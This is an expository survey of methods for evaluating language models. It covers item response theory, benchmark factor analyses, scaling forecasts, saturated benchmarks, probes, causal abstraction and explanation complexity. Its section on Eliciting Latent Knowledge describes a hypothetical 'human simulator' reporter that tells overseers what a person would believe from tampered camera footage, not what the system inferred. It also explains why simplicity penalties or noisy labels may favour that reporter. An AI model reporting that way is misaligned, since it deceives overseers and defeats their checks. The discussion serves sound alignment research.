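If a model's ability equals a question's difficulty, the probability of a correct answer is 50%, and if ability is one unit higher, the probability is 73%. Fuller versions of the formula add a parameter for how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and a floor for guessing. With four answer options the floor is 25%, which raises the 73% to 80%. Because difficulty is separate from ability, taking only hard questions doesn't lower a model's ability estimate.

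When a question needs two abilities, a *compensatory* model adds them, so strength in one makes up for weakness in the other. A *noncompensatory* model calculates a separate probability of success for each ability and multiplies the two. Suppose a learned model is three units above what a question needs in one ability and three units below in the other. Adding gives a 50% chance of success, but multiplying gives 95% × 5%, or about 5%.

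### How many abilities does planning take?

In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026), Huang, Zhang and colleagues used item response theory to ask whether language models have one planning ability or several. Their benchmark has eight tasks with 130 questions each. One task is to list the actions that are currently possible, and another is to name an action that can never become possible. Nine open-weight models answered under three conditions: directly, after step-by-step reasoning, and with a scratchpad. The researchers treated each combination of model and condition as a separate test-taker, which gave 27 test-takers and 28,080 answers.

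They compared models with one to four abilities, combined by adding or by multiplying. For cross-validation, they held out a random fifth of the answers at a time and measured the average loss on them. Lower is better in the last three columns:

| Abilities | Combined by | Parameters | AIC | BIC | Held-out loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 1,089 | 21,244.7 | 21,459.5 | 0.3571 |
| 2 | adding | 2,178 | 23,032.8 | 23,462.3 | 0.3528 |
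| 2 | multiplying | 2,178 | 20,978.2 | 21,407.8 | 0.3249 |
| 3 | multiplying | 3,267 | 22,823.8 | 23,468.1 | 0.3208 |
| 4 | multiplying | 4,356 | 24,773.3 | 25,632.4 | 0.3194 |

AIC and BIC are lowest with two abilities, while the held-out loss is lowest with four. Huang and colleagues chose two, partly because the second ability accounts for 85% of the total improvement in held-out loss and partly because two are easier to interpret. They acknowledge that the lower loss with four abilities is not a sign of overfitting. They don't report how much the losses vary between folds, so it is hard to tell whether the small improvements from the third and fourth abilities are real.

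BIC favors two abilities over one, but this result is sensitive to the sample size, n. BIC's penalty is the number of parameters times ln n, and the printed values imply that n is 9, the number of language models. With the 27 test-takers as n, BIC would be about 22,656 for one ability and 23,800 for two, so it would favor one. There is a case for using nine, since three runs of the same model aren't independent, but even n = 10 would reverse the result.

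AIC has a different problem, which is that its penalty is too large here. Dividing AIC by twice the number of answers gives a forecast of the loss per answer on new data, which we can compare with the held-out loss. This forecast is above the training loss by 0.078 with two abilities and 0.155 with four, but the measured held-out loss is above it by only about 0.029 and 0.033. This is probably because Huang and colleagues used priors that pulled the parameters towards zero, which left each extra parameter less free to fit noise than it would be under AIC's assumptions. The held-out loss is therefore the better guide for predicting more answers from these test-takers on these questions, and it mildly favours more than two abilities.

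Predicting the held-out answers is still an in-distribution test, because they are random cells of the table and the same test-takers and questions also appear in the data used for fitting. None of the three criteria shows whether two abilities would be enough for a new language model or a new kind of planning problem.

The comparison between adding and multiplying abilities is also less informative than it looks. The additive formula sums a test-taker's abilities and subtracts a single difficulty for the question. Because the sum is one number, this is the one-ability model with extra parameters, and it was bound to predict held-out answers about as well as that model. A fairer comparison would use an additive model with different ability weights for each question, like the loadings in a factor model.

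Huang and colleagues interpret the first ability as working out what actions do, and the second as working out which situations are reachable. The first rises steeply with model size, while the second hardly changes. To test this interpretation, they gave a model with 27 billion parameters a complete list of the facts that could become true. Its accuracy on questions about reachable facts rose from 57% to 70%, and its estimated second ability rose while the first showed no clear change. An experiment like this is better evidence for separate abilities than a lower AIC. However, accuracy barely moved on the other two tasks that depend mainly on the second ability (from 54% to 52% and from 7% to 10%), so the interpretation depends heavily on one task.

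### Four abilities, or 128

Other researchers have applied the same criteria to other data and chosen very different numbers of abilities. Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, analysed 285 language models from 170 families on 12 benchmarks. In their framework, a model's abilities are its family's starting level plus an effect of its size and the amount of its training data. They computed AIC for one to twelve abilities and chose four, because AIC fell sharply up to three and levelled off after four. Choosing the point where a curve flattens requires some judgement and can lead to fewer abilities than choosing the lowest AIC.

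The researchers dealt with rotation by using *anchors*, which are benchmarks assumed to depend on only one ability. A maths benchmark defines the first ability, and benchmarks of instruction following, common sense and logical reasoning define the rest. This makes the abilities easy to name, but the names come from the choice of anchors, not from the scores.

In *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, Zheng and Yang (2026) looked for questions that favour one family of models over another when the models have equal ability. They needed enough dimensions to predict each answer well from ability alone, but they didn't need to name the abilities. They used individual answers from five benchmarks, with between 1,823 and 5,000 models on each. For each benchmark, they split the people and groups who had uploaded the models into two halves and chose the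 number of dimensions separately in each half, from the powers of two from 1 to 256.

In five of these ten folds, the held-out loss was lowest at the largest number of dimensions the fold allowed, so the best number may be even higher. Zheng and Yang used the *one-standard-error rule*, which selects the smallest number of dimensions whose loss is within one standard error of the lowest. For example, if the lowest loss is 0.400 with a standard error of 0.005, the rule selects the smallest number of dimensions with a loss of at most 0.405. This gave 8 dimensions for one benchmark and 128 for two others.

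The rule gives up a little accuracy for simplicity, and how much depends on the standard error. A larger sample of models shrinks the standard error, which tends to raise the chosen number of dimensions. Zheng and Yang computed the standard error as though the models were independent. Many probably aren't, since one person may upload several versions of the same model, so the standard error may be too small and the chosen numbers of dimensions too large.

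These choices can affect conclusions about particular models. Zheng and Yang rescored the models using only the questions with the least family bias. Among pairs of models from different families that had originally scored within one percentage point of each other on MMLU, a benchmark of academic questions, 41% changed order. With random question sets of the same size, 16% did. When they estimated the abilities by another method, the rule gave 64 dimensions for MMLU instead of 128, and only 26% of the pairs changed order, still more than chance would produce.

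Different analyses of the same benchmark can find a few dimensions or more than a hundred. BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) is a set of reasoning tasks such as tracking shuffled objects and detecting sarcasm. Zheng and Yang's rule gave 128 dimensions for its 5,761 individual questions. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found five factors in the average scores on 19 BBH subtasks. Most of those averages cover 250 questions, which hides most differences between single questions. The number of factors therefore depends on how detailed the data are, how many models they cover, and whether the researcher wants factors to predict with or to name, so it is not a count of a model's abilities.

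### Why the leading factor can be model size

Kearns used results for 4,395 models from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public site that ran the same benchmarks on thousands of models with public weights. In an ordinary factor model, one dominant factor explained 72% of the variance shared by the 19 subtasks and had the largest loading on 15 of them. Earlier studies had found similar factors, and one called its factor "Artificial General Ability". But the logarithm of the number of parameters accounted for 47% of the variation in Kearns's factor.

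A factor like this can arise without any shared ability. Suppose scores on each test have a correlation of 0.7 with the log of model size, and the tests have nothing else in common. Any two tests will then have a correlation of 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. A single factor with a loading of 0.7 on every test reproduces all these correlations exactly. That factor is model size, even though the sizes were not an input to the fitting procedure.

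Size seems to explain only part of the correlation between subtasks in Kearns's data. After Kearns subtracted the best prediction based on size, the average correlation fell only from 0.64 to 0.48. More than half of the variation in the leading factor was also unrelated to the number of parameters, though some of that may reflect the amount of training data, which also varies between models. The factor could correlate with size and still measure an ability, because larger models may be better at reasoning in general. But because of that correlation, an evaluator can't tell from a high factor score alone whether a model is unusually capable or just large.

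Mixing large and small models can reverse the correlation between two tests. In *BenchScope* (2026), Sha and Zhao compared a maths benchmark with MuSR, which tests reasoning about short narratives. The correlation was about +0.5 across 4,576 models but −0.64 in a selected group of 188, a reversal they attribute to model size. An evaluator choosing among those 188 models would be wrong to assume that the best at maths will also be good at MuSR.

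The formula 1/Σλ² estimates how many separate signals a set of scores contains, where each λ is the share of variance that one component explains. If one component explains everything, the result is 1, and if six explain equal shares, it is 6. For the leaderboard's six headline scores, the result was 1.7 across all the models and between 1.5 and 2.2 within seven subgroups. So the number of apparent abilities depends on which models are tested, and it can change when a new kind of model is added.

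### Fit indices with and without size

Kearns's remedy was the *structured capabilities model*, in which each ability depends on log size, with room for variation that size doesn't explain. Kearns also converted the scores to a logistic scale, because a score can't keep rising in a straight line near 100%. The results below use that scale. The comparative fit index (CFI) and the root-mean-square error of approximation (RMSEA) measure how well a model reproduces the relationships in the data. A higher CFI is better, and lower values are better for the other measures.

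| Model | CFI | RMSEA | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factors only | 0.984 | 0.062 | 222,038 | 222,703 |
| Factors that depend on size | 0.978 | 0.068 | 218,743 | 219,439 |

CFI and RMSEA slightly favour the model without size, while AIC and BIC favour the structured model, which includes it. Kearns concludes that the structured model is more parsimonious, but it has five more parameters than its rival, which add penalties of 10 points to its AIC and about 42 to its BIC. Its lead of roughly 3,300 points comes entirely from a higher likelihood, and it had the advantage of using data on every model's size. AIC and BIC therefore show that size helps to predict scores, which nobody disputes, but not that the general factor was an illusion.

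Kearns's results suggest that the straight-line assumption was another cause of the dominant factor. When Kearns dropped that assumption and used a logistic scale, the three largest factors explained 41%, 37% and 14% of the shared variance without size in the model, and 41%, 36% and 14% with it. No factor dominated even without size, and adding size made hardly any difference.

### Predicting the top scores from the rest

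To forecast with these abilities, an evaluator needs to know how well they predict scores that weren't used in the fit. Kearns held out one subtask at a time and estimated every model's abilities from the other 18. Kearns then used the bottom 80% of scores on the held-out subtask to estimate how those scores depend on the abilities, and used that relationship to predict the top 20%. This imitates a real forecasting problem, where weaker models already have scores on a test and stronger ones don't.

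The structured model had two rivals. One predicts scores from size alone. The other, called an *observational scaling law*, replaces the factors with principal components, which are the combinations of scores that capture the most variance. Principal components have no separate error term for each test, so they can mistake the quirks of one test for ability. These are the average squared errors on the logistic scale:

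| Prediction from | Bottom 80% | Top 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Factors that depend on size | 0.860 | 1.156 |
| Principal components | 0.907 | 1.473 |
| Size alone | 1.699 | 3.561 |

Scores on other subtasks clearly help, since both methods that use them have less than half the error of predictions from size alone on the top scores. The evidence that factors beat principal components is weak. Factors did better on 12 of the 19 subtasks, and a fair coin would land heads at least that often 18% of the time. The difference in the averages is not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and about 70% of it comes from a single subtask, in which the model works out when a person was free during the day. All the subtasks come from one multiple-choice benchmark, so the test provides little evidence about tasks where a model has to write out an answer or use tools.

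Cai and colleagues tested their framework on withheld models, most of them larger than the related models they kept for fitting. For example, they predicted the scores of the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 after removing it and everything derived from it. For each score, they gave a range that should contain the true value 95% of the time, and nearly all the ranges contained it. The ranges were wide for MuSR and for a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, where scores don't rise cleanly with size. Predicting only a single number per benchmark would have hidden that difference. However, the withheld models had close relatives in the fitting data, and a model from a new developer would not.

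### Choosing a curve for larger models

Forecasts for larger models also depend on the shape of the curve. For training and test losses, researchers often use a power law, in which the loss falls by a constant proportion each time the model grows tenfold. Many add a floor that the loss can approach but never reach. The floor adds one parameter, and its effect may be very hard to detect in the available data.

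Suppose the true loss is 2 + N^(−0.3), where N is a model's size relative to the smallest one trained. A developer trains models with N = 1, 3.2 and 10 and fits a power law without a floor to their losses. The best fit is about 2.99 × N^(−0.079).

| Relative size | True loss, with a floor | Fitted curve, without a floor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 2.99 |
| 3.2 | 2.71 | 2.73 |
| 10 | 2.50 | 2.49 |
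| 100 | 2.25 | 2.08 |
| 1,000 | 2.13 | 1.73 |

Within the range of the data, the curves differ by at most 0.02. If the measured losses vary by about 0.03 from run to run, AIC will select the curve without a floor roughly 70% of the time, because adding the floor improves the fit by less than the penalty for including it. This choice matters little for sizes between 1 and 10, but at 1,000 it makes the forecast 0.4 too low.

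The developer can instead choose the curve with the lower error on a larger run that was not used in the fit. At N = 100 the curves are 0.17 apart, nearly six times the noise, so one such run would usually be enough to choose between them. The larger run takes far more compute than the runs used for fitting, and it tests the curves only up to that size, so two curves that both fit well at 100 may still differ at 10,000.

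Kearns's subtask about when a person was free shows the same problem with real scores. Factors and principal components fitted the bottom 80% almost equally well, with errors of 1.69 and 1.75, but their errors on the top 20% were 5.9 and 10.1.

### When models have outgrown the test

A benchmark becomes *saturated* when the strongest models all get nearly everything right, so their scores no longer distinguish them. In item response theory, a perfect score is consistent with any sufficiently high ability, so it gives a lower limit on ability but no upper limit.

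*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested whether the way a model solves easy questions predicts how it will do on hard ones. The researchers ran the test on past models, using those from one half-year as references to forecast those from the next. They called a question saturated if the three strongest reference models had all answered it correctly. They gave the forecasting methods only transcripts of correct answers to saturated questions, so the forecasts couldn't draw on mistakes. The goal was to predict each new model's ability on the remaining questions, which the researchers estimated with item response theory.

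The best method had a language model compare two transcripts at a time and judge which solver was more capable. Its average squared error was 0.26 on 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026. A baseline that gave every new model the average ability of the reference models had an error 5.3 times as large. Three other methods used simple features such as transcript length, a numerical summary of the text, or a judge's score for one transcript at a time. Their errors were between 0.86 and 1.01, and none was significantly better than the baseline. The baseline is easy to beat because new models are usually better than the average model from the previous half-year. A forecast that assumed the usual rate of improvement would be harder to beat.

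The comparison method's errors were fairly similar across domains, at 0.18 for coding, 0.20 for cybersecurity, 0.27 for science and 0.31 for maths. An error of 0.26 corresponds to about half a unit of ability, which under the simple formula above would turn a true 50% chance of success into a forecast of about 62%. Much of the useful information was in the models' written reasoning, and when the researchers removed it from the transcripts, the error more than tripled in every domain except maths. This limits the method for many commercial models, whose developers don't release the full reasoning.

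The method was less reliable in earlier periods. In maths and science, where the researchers could go back to early 2024, it failed to beat the baseline in four of ten tests. One failure came in early 2025, with the study's first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Judges calibrated on the models of late 2024 underestimated them. An evaluator at the time could not have found this by testing the method on the reference models, because those all came before the reasoning models.

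## Limiting the complexity of an explanation

Scores and transcripts show an evaluator what a model does. Some evaluators also look inside the network for an explanation of how it works, such as "it finds the bird's feet and answers 'water bird' if they are webbed". If that explanation is right, the network should also recognise a duck on grass. For each picture, every layer of the network produces a list of numbers, called its *internal state*. These numbers aren't labelled with terms like "webbed feet", so the evaluator needs a map from them to the explanation's terms.

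Without a limit on the map's complexity, the explanation may not describe anything the network does. Suppose a layer's state contains enough information to reconstruct the whole picture. A complex enough map could reconstruct it, find the feet, and determine whether they are webbed. The map would be right on every picture, even if the network used only the background. The evaluator would then wrongly credit the network with the foot detection done by the map.

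### Probes and control tasks

Researchers met this problem early with *probes*, which are small models trained to read a property from a network's internal states while the network stays fixed. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) studied probes that read parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model. The probe had to assign each word in a sentence one of 45 tags, such as "singular noun". A high score could mean that ELMo's states encode grammar, or it could mean that the states only identify the word and the probe learned from its training data which tag usually goes with it.

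Hewitt and Liang invented *control tasks* to test whether a probe predicts part-of-speech tags from information in ELMo's representations or by memorizing them. They gave each word a random tag that stayed the same in every sentence, so "dog" might always be an adverb. ELMo cannot have learned these tags, so a probe can predict them only by memorizing which word has which tag. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's *selectivity* as its accuracy on real tags minus its accuracy on random ones.

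| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large probe is 0.1 percentage points more accurate than the linear probe on real tags and 21.6 points more accurate on random ones, so the extra capacity is mostly useful for memorizing. Dropout, a popular remedy for overfitting that switches off random units during training, did not help. A moderate amount lowered the large probe's selectivity to 4.1. A small generalization gap doesn't rule out memorization, because most words in new sentences also occurred in training, and a memorized list of tags works on them too.

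Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on ELMo's first layer and 96.6% on its second, but its selectivity was 26.0 on the first and 31.4 on the second. The first layer's slightly higher accuracy may only reflect that words are easier to identify from it.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the random tags don't resemble language. "Love" is a noun in some sentences and a verb in others, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best possible probe for that task just memorizes each word's tag. A low control score therefore shows that a probe is bad at memorizing words, which is only one of the ways it could solve the task itself. Control tasks remain standard nonetheless, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, presents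 them as the baseline for probes.

### Measuring a probe in bits

Selectivity depends heavily on the probe's settings, so researchers have to search for settings that make it high. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) replaced accuracy with description length, the number of bits needed to send the tags to someone who already has the internal states. This number includes the bits for both the probe and its mistakes.

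They computed the total in two ways. One was prequential coding, which adds up the probe's loss as it learns. The other, called a *variational code*, charges for the probe's weights directly:

total = KL(β‖α) + expected bits to encode the tags

Here α is a distribution over weights that sender and receiver agree on in advance, and β is the distribution after training. As in the PAC-Bayes bound, weights that tolerate noise keep the KL term small.

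The table gives their results for a probe with two hidden layers. Each cell shows the figure for real tags, then the figure for random tags. Lengths are in thousands of bits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy | Variational code | Prequential code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 / 96.3 | 163 / 267 | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 85 / 470 | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 103 / 612 | 115 / 717 |

Layer 0 represents each word without its context. Real tags take about 100,000 fewer bits to encode there than random ones, presumably because similar words tend to share a part of speech and the probe can use a general rule. Accuracy alone would suggest that the layer contains nothing about grammar, because the probe is more accurate on random tags than on real ones, which makes its selectivity negative. On layer 1, the accuracies differ by less than six points, but the variational code is 5.5 times as long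 for random tags as for real ones. The two codes agree closely, and Voita and Titov found that the code lengths stayed stable across ten probe settings. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still uses the method.

A short code shows that the information is easy to read from the states, but the network may not use it. For example, a bird classifier could represent webbed feet clearly without using them to identify birds. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) lists this among the objections to probes that researchers have pursued since 2019. Its own probes have little capacity to limit, because each is the difference between the average internal states for two contrasting sets of prompts. They are also scored on other data. Even so, the paper compares them with random labels and random directions.

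### Swapping parts of the internal state

Researchers can test whether a network uses a piece of information by changing that information inside the network and seeing what happens to the output. *Causal abstraction* uses this method to test whether a network carries out a given algorithm. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines what the test shows when the map between the network's internal states and the algorithm's variables can be arbitrarily complex.

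One of their tasks takes four items as input. The answer is yes if both pairs match (the first item equals the second and the third equals the fourth) or if neither pair does. A natural algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two results.

Suppose the input is A, A, B, C. The left pair matches and the right pair doesn't, so the answer is no. On a second input, D, E, F, F, the left pair doesn't match. The researcher takes the part of the network's state that supposedly holds the left result, copies it from the second run into the first, and lets the first run continue. According to the algorithm, neither pair now matches, so the answer should change to yes. This swap is called an *interchange intervention*. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of these swaps after which the network gives the answer that the algorithm predicts.

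The left result may be spread over many neurons, so the researcher usually applies an *alignment map* before the swap. This reversible function rewrites a layer's state as another list of numbers of the same length. The researcher swaps some of the new numbers and converts the list back. Sutter and colleagues compared three kinds of map. The simplest leaves the state unchanged, so it can only find results stored in particular neurons. A linear map can also find results that lie along directions in the state, and a non-linear map, which is a reversible neural network, can find much more complicated arrangements. They trained the linear and non-linear maps so that the swaps would have the effects the algorithm predicts.

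They prove that if the map is unrestricted, any algorithm that gives the right answers on a task perfectly matches any network that solves the task, under four other assumptions. The possible inputs must be countable, as they are for text and digital images. Different inputs must produce different states in every layer, so that no information about the input is lost. For every layer and every possible answer, some state of that layer must lead the network to give that answer. The network must also have room for the algorithm's steps in the right order, with at least one number to spare in each layer.

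Sutter and colleagues defend these as reasonable for modern networks, though not universal. They prove that a transformer with random real-valued parameters almost surely does not merge different inputs into one state, but some networks do.

The proof builds the map layer by layer. Each state identifies the input that produced it, so the map can compute the algorithm's intermediate results from the state and write each one into its own slot. A swap creates a combination of numbers that no single input produces. Since this combination never arises in ordinary use, the map can convert it back into any unused state, and the proof uses one for which the network gives the required answer. The third assumption guarantees that such a state exists. Doing this for every swap gives a perfect match.

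In this construction, the map carries out the algorithm and the network only has to turn the chosen state into an answer. The same construction works for another algorithm, which checks the left pair first and does everything else in a single step. A perfect match therefore doesn't show which of the two algorithms the network uses, or whether it uses either.

### A perfect match with an untrained network

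The theorem proves only that such a map exists. Sutter and colleagues stress that it does not guarantee that anyone can learn the map from limited data, or that a learned map will work on unseen inputs. They describe the map in the proof as an extreme form of overfitting because it relies on perfect knowledge of the network and of every state that can arise. Their experiments tested how closely trained maps approximate it.

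Sutter and colleagues used a small three-layer network for the matching-pairs task. With linear maps, the natural algorithm fitted well in the early layers and much worse in the third, which an evaluator might take as evidence about where the network does the comparison. With non-linear maps, the fit was nearly perfect in every layer. The most complicated maps also reached more than 80% on networks with random parameters. One algorithm, which copies the first item and does everything else in one step, stayed near 50% with all three kinds of map. They attribute this to the limited size of their non-linear map.

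In the second task, a language model given "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" should continue with "Juana". The candidate algorithm chooses the name by checking whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. Sutter and colleagues tested four sizes of Pythia, a family of open models, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the two largest learned the task. With a non-linear map, the algorithm matched all four with 100% accuracy before the models had any training.

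An untrained model doesn't solve the task, which violates the theorem's last assumption, so the experiment covers a case that the theorem doesn't. The maps worked on held-out sentences but failed when the test sentences used names absent from training.

The complexity of the map did provide some information. The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer map gave a nearly perfect match at every stage, including before training, so the difference between the trained and untrained networks was about zero. Maps with one or two layers reached a perfect match only later in training, and linear maps came close only in the fully trained model. A match is therefore more informative if a simple map achieves it, and still more so if the same kind of map fails on an untrained copy of the network, which serves as a control task.

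Allowing only linear maps would rule out the worst of these results, but it requires assuming that the network stores its information linearly. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that some language models represent the days of the week on a circle and numbers on a helix. A linear map might miss such a feature even if the network depends on it. Linear maps can also perform part of the task themselves, since they sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy on it. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when there is independent reason to think that a feature is linear, but otherwise see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow.

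### Thousands of explanations of one small network

Strictly limiting the map still doesn't guarantee a single explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They allowed only very simple maps, in which a neuron's activation stands for 0 in one range and 1 in another.

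There are many ways to build XOR from simpler steps. One algorithm checks that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another checks whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, then outputs 1 if either is true. As explanations, these algorithms describe different computations inside the network, although they always give the same answers.

The network was small enough for the researchers to list every *circuit*, meaning every subset of its neurons and connections that could carry a signal from input to output. They found 85 circuits that compute XOR perfectly by themselves. On average, each had 536 consistent interpretations of its neurons as logic gates, for a total of 45,543 explanations. The researchers also took two candidate algorithms and used interchange interventions to test where the network might carry them out. They found 159 perfect matches,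 including some for each algorithm.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations found by the circuit search rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced this number, but the reduction levelled off after about four gates. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. The researchers could not search the earlier layers.

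Méloux and colleagues doubt that a complexity penalty is enough to choose between explanations, because many candidates are about equally simple, and they see no good reason to reject an entirely different explanation for having one more neuron. If each extra bit halves the odds, an extra neuron that takes three bits to specify makes an explanation only eight times less probable, which is too little to single out one explanation among thousands.

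An evaluator who only wants to predict the network's answers or change them in a known way may not need to choose between explanations, because any explanation that allows this is good enough. Méloux and colleagues take this position seriously. But an evaluator who wants to know what the network will do on unfamiliar inputs has to choose, because explanations that agree on the old inputs may disagree on the new ones.

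### The reporter that predicts what people believe

In other cases one explanation is clearly simpler, but it may be the wrong one. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Its *predictor* forecasts what a camera will show after a given series of actions. If the predictor can forecast what the camera will show after a thief has tampered with it, the predictor's internal states must in some sense reflect the tampering. The designers therefore train a second part, the *reporter*, to read those states and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

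A reporter is a probe that answers in ordinary language. The designers can train it only on cases simple enough for people to know the right answer, and at least two rules get all of those cases right. The *direct translator* puts what the predictor has inferred about the diamond into words. The *human simulator* gives the answer a person would believe after watching the video. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the camera, the direct translator answers no when asked whether the diamond is still there, and the human simulator answers yes.

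One proposal is to penalize complicated reporters. The human simulator has to contain a model of how people draw conclusions from video, which takes a long description. The translator might be short by comparison. For instance, if the predictor stores what is at every position in the vault, the translator only has to check each position for the diamond.

The counterexample is a predictor whose concepts are very different from ours. A translator for those concepts can be long, and may get longer as the predictor becomes more sophisticated. The human simulator's length depends mainly on how people think, so it stays about the same. Suppose the simulator takes 10,000 bits, and the translator takes 2,000 bits for a modest predictor and 20,000 for a much more capable one. The penalty then selects the translator for the modest predictor and the simulator for the capable one, whose plans are harder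 for people to check.

Mistakes in the training answers further favor the human simulator, because it reproduces them and the translator doesn't. If 1% of the answers are wrong, correcting the translator to match them takes about 0.08 bits per answer. Even with the modest predictor, the translator's 8,000-bit advantage would disappear after about 100,000 answers.

Christiano and colleagues also considered penalizing computation time instead of length. They thought this gave the translator a real but not guaranteed advantage, since a predictor can again be complicated enough to make translation the slower option. *Prizes for ELK proposals*, an announcement inviting solutions, warns that if designers search for just any mapping from the AI's model of the world to a person's, they may get the human simulator.

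The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a different kind of penalty, which would favor reporters whose answers vary more. The human simulator's answers vary less because it gives the same answer whether the diamond is safe or stolen, as long as the video looks the same. But a bad reporter can also vary its answers by using the predictor's state as a source of random numbers. It picks one at random from the situations a person would consider possible given the video and answers as though it were real, so its answers vary without reflecting what the predictor has inferred.

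### Splitting behaviour into goals and planning

The same problem arises when someone tries to infer what an agent wants from what it does. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) splits an agent's behaviour into a *reward function*, which measures how good each action is in each situation, and a *planner*, which turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner includes the agent's biases and mistakes.

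Suppose someone eats cake every afternoon and regrets it every evening. A sensible explanation is that they want to be healthy but give too much weight to immediate pleasure. But the behaviour also fits three degenerate explanations. The person may want nothing and just act this way. They may be perfectly rational and want exactly what they do, including the cake and the regret. Or they may want the opposite of everything they do and choose the worst action every time. Watching them in more situations doesn't rule out these explanations, because each can fit any behaviour.

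A preference for simplicity should rule out such explanations, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it doesn't. Any planner and reward function together determine the behaviour, so a description of the pair becomes a description of the behaviour with the addition of a short program of, say, *a* bits. A degenerate pair is just the behaviour with a short wrapper of *b* bits, such as "wants whatever it does". Therefore

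length of a degenerate pair ≤ length of the behaviour + b ≤ length of any pair + a + b

and no explanation can be shorter than the degenerate ones by more than a few bits. Armstrong and Mindermann expect the sensible explanation to be longer, because it also has to specify which actions are mistakes. They describe the result as semi-formal, since it depends on a "reasonable" choice of description language.

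They add that reversing both parts of the sensible explanation gives another of about the same length, in which the cake eater wants to be unhealthy but plans so badly that they usually fail. An assistant that used this explanation would work against the person's health.

Critics reply that the same argument would also undermine ordinary physics. Physicists split events into laws and starting conditions, and that split has degenerate versions too, such as a "law" that lists everything that will ever happen. If simplicity can't rule out a degenerate split of human behaviour, it seems that it can't rule out the degenerate versions in physics either. Some people accept this and conclude that simplicity is never enough by itself.

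The inequality shows only that degenerate pairs are close to the shortest, so a sensible pair could still be shorter. Suppose the most compact description of someone's behaviour consists of a planner and a reward function. Each degenerate pair then has to contain that description plus a wrapper, which makes it a few bits longer than the sensible pair. Whether this happens depends largely on whether people have anything like a reward function in their heads. If they don't, the simplest account of their behaviour won't mention goals. It may predict what they do very well, while the simplest planner and reward function that anyone can extract from it are still degenerate.

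Even if the sensible pair is simpler than the reversed one, the difference may be tiny. A difference of three bits would give odds of only 8 to 1, which is not much protection when the two explanations imply opposite actions. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs extra assumptions about which goals or mistakes are plausible. People often agree about when others are being irrational, so their judgements might be one source of such assumptions.

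An evaluator can also look at an AI model's internal states, which might show that the model stores a goal and uses it to plan. But identifying a goal in those states requires a map from states to goals, and the evaluator has to limit the complexity of that map too.

### Weighing simplicity against other virtues

Philosophers of science have long treated simplicity as one of several qualities that make an explanation good. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, apply this idea to explanations of neural networks. They distinguish three measures of simplicity: the number of things an explanation mentions, its description length, and the length of the shortest program that could generate it.

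An explanation that uses fewer features can still have a longer description. A *sparse autoencoder* rewrites a network's internal state as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Suppose one autoencoder uses 10 features from a dictionary of 1,000 for a typical state, while another uses 8 from a dictionary of a million. The second explanation is simpler if we count features. But it takes about 10 bits to pick out one feature from 1,000 and about 20 to pick out one from a million, so naming the features takes roughly 100 bits with the small dictionary and 160 with the large one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that description length gives a principled way to choose the dictionary's size, which the usual count of active features does not.

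They consider two other virtues as important as simplicity for choosing between explanations. An explanation is *hard to vary* if no small edit to it would raise

log(probability of the data given the explanation) − complexity

In the same units, this is the negative of the total description length, so the virtue is a form of complexity penalty. It counts against explanations with parts that can be adjusted freely to fit any data. Some features in sparse autoencoders are like this, because they help reconstruct the network's internal state but hardly affect what the network does. The other virtue is *fruitfulness*, the probability that an explanation gives to data that were unavailable when it was devised, which no penalty computed on the old data can measure.

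Other virtues include making precise predictions and unification, which means explaining many observations with the same parts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi find that circuit explanations do well on accuracy but poorly on unification, since researchers usually study one circuit at a time. The virtues can conflict, and the framework does not give a formula for combining them. It can show that one explanation is worse than another in every respect, but in many pairs, each explanation will be better in some way.

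A method called *compact proofs* makes it possible to measure the conflict between accuracy and simplicity. The researcher uses an explanation of a network to prove a lower bound on the network's accuracy on some distribution. Running the network on every input gives the best possible bound but takes the most computation. A good explanation allows a much shorter proof with a bound almost as high. Nobody yet knows how to get useful bounds this way for large models.

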